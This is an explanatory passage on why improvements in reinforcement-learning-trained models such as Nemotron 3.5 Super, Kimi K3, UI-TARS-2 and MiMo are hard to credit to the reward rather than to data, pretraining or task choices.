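Developers change the data, the model and the amount of training along with the reward. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3.5 Super an extra round of training on software projects before any reinforcement learning, then trained versions with and without that round in the same way. The extra round raised the success rate on a set of long coding tasks from 6.4% to 10.4%. Someone who compared only the finished models could have credited that gain to the reward. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency to the design of *Kimi K3* (2026) and to better training and data recipes.

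*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) reports a 68.7% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, and the team suggests that methods developed for operating screens also work in other kinds of environment. But a score on software tasks can't show that letting the model judge its own web runs was better than writing checks for them.

The share of training that a developer gives to checkable tasks doesn't show how well those tasks train a model. Coding makes up 68% of MiMo's tasks, perhaps partly because public software projects supply so many problems that already have tests. Xiaomi also chose its security tasks partly because a public collection offered tens of thousands of bugs that people had already confirmed.
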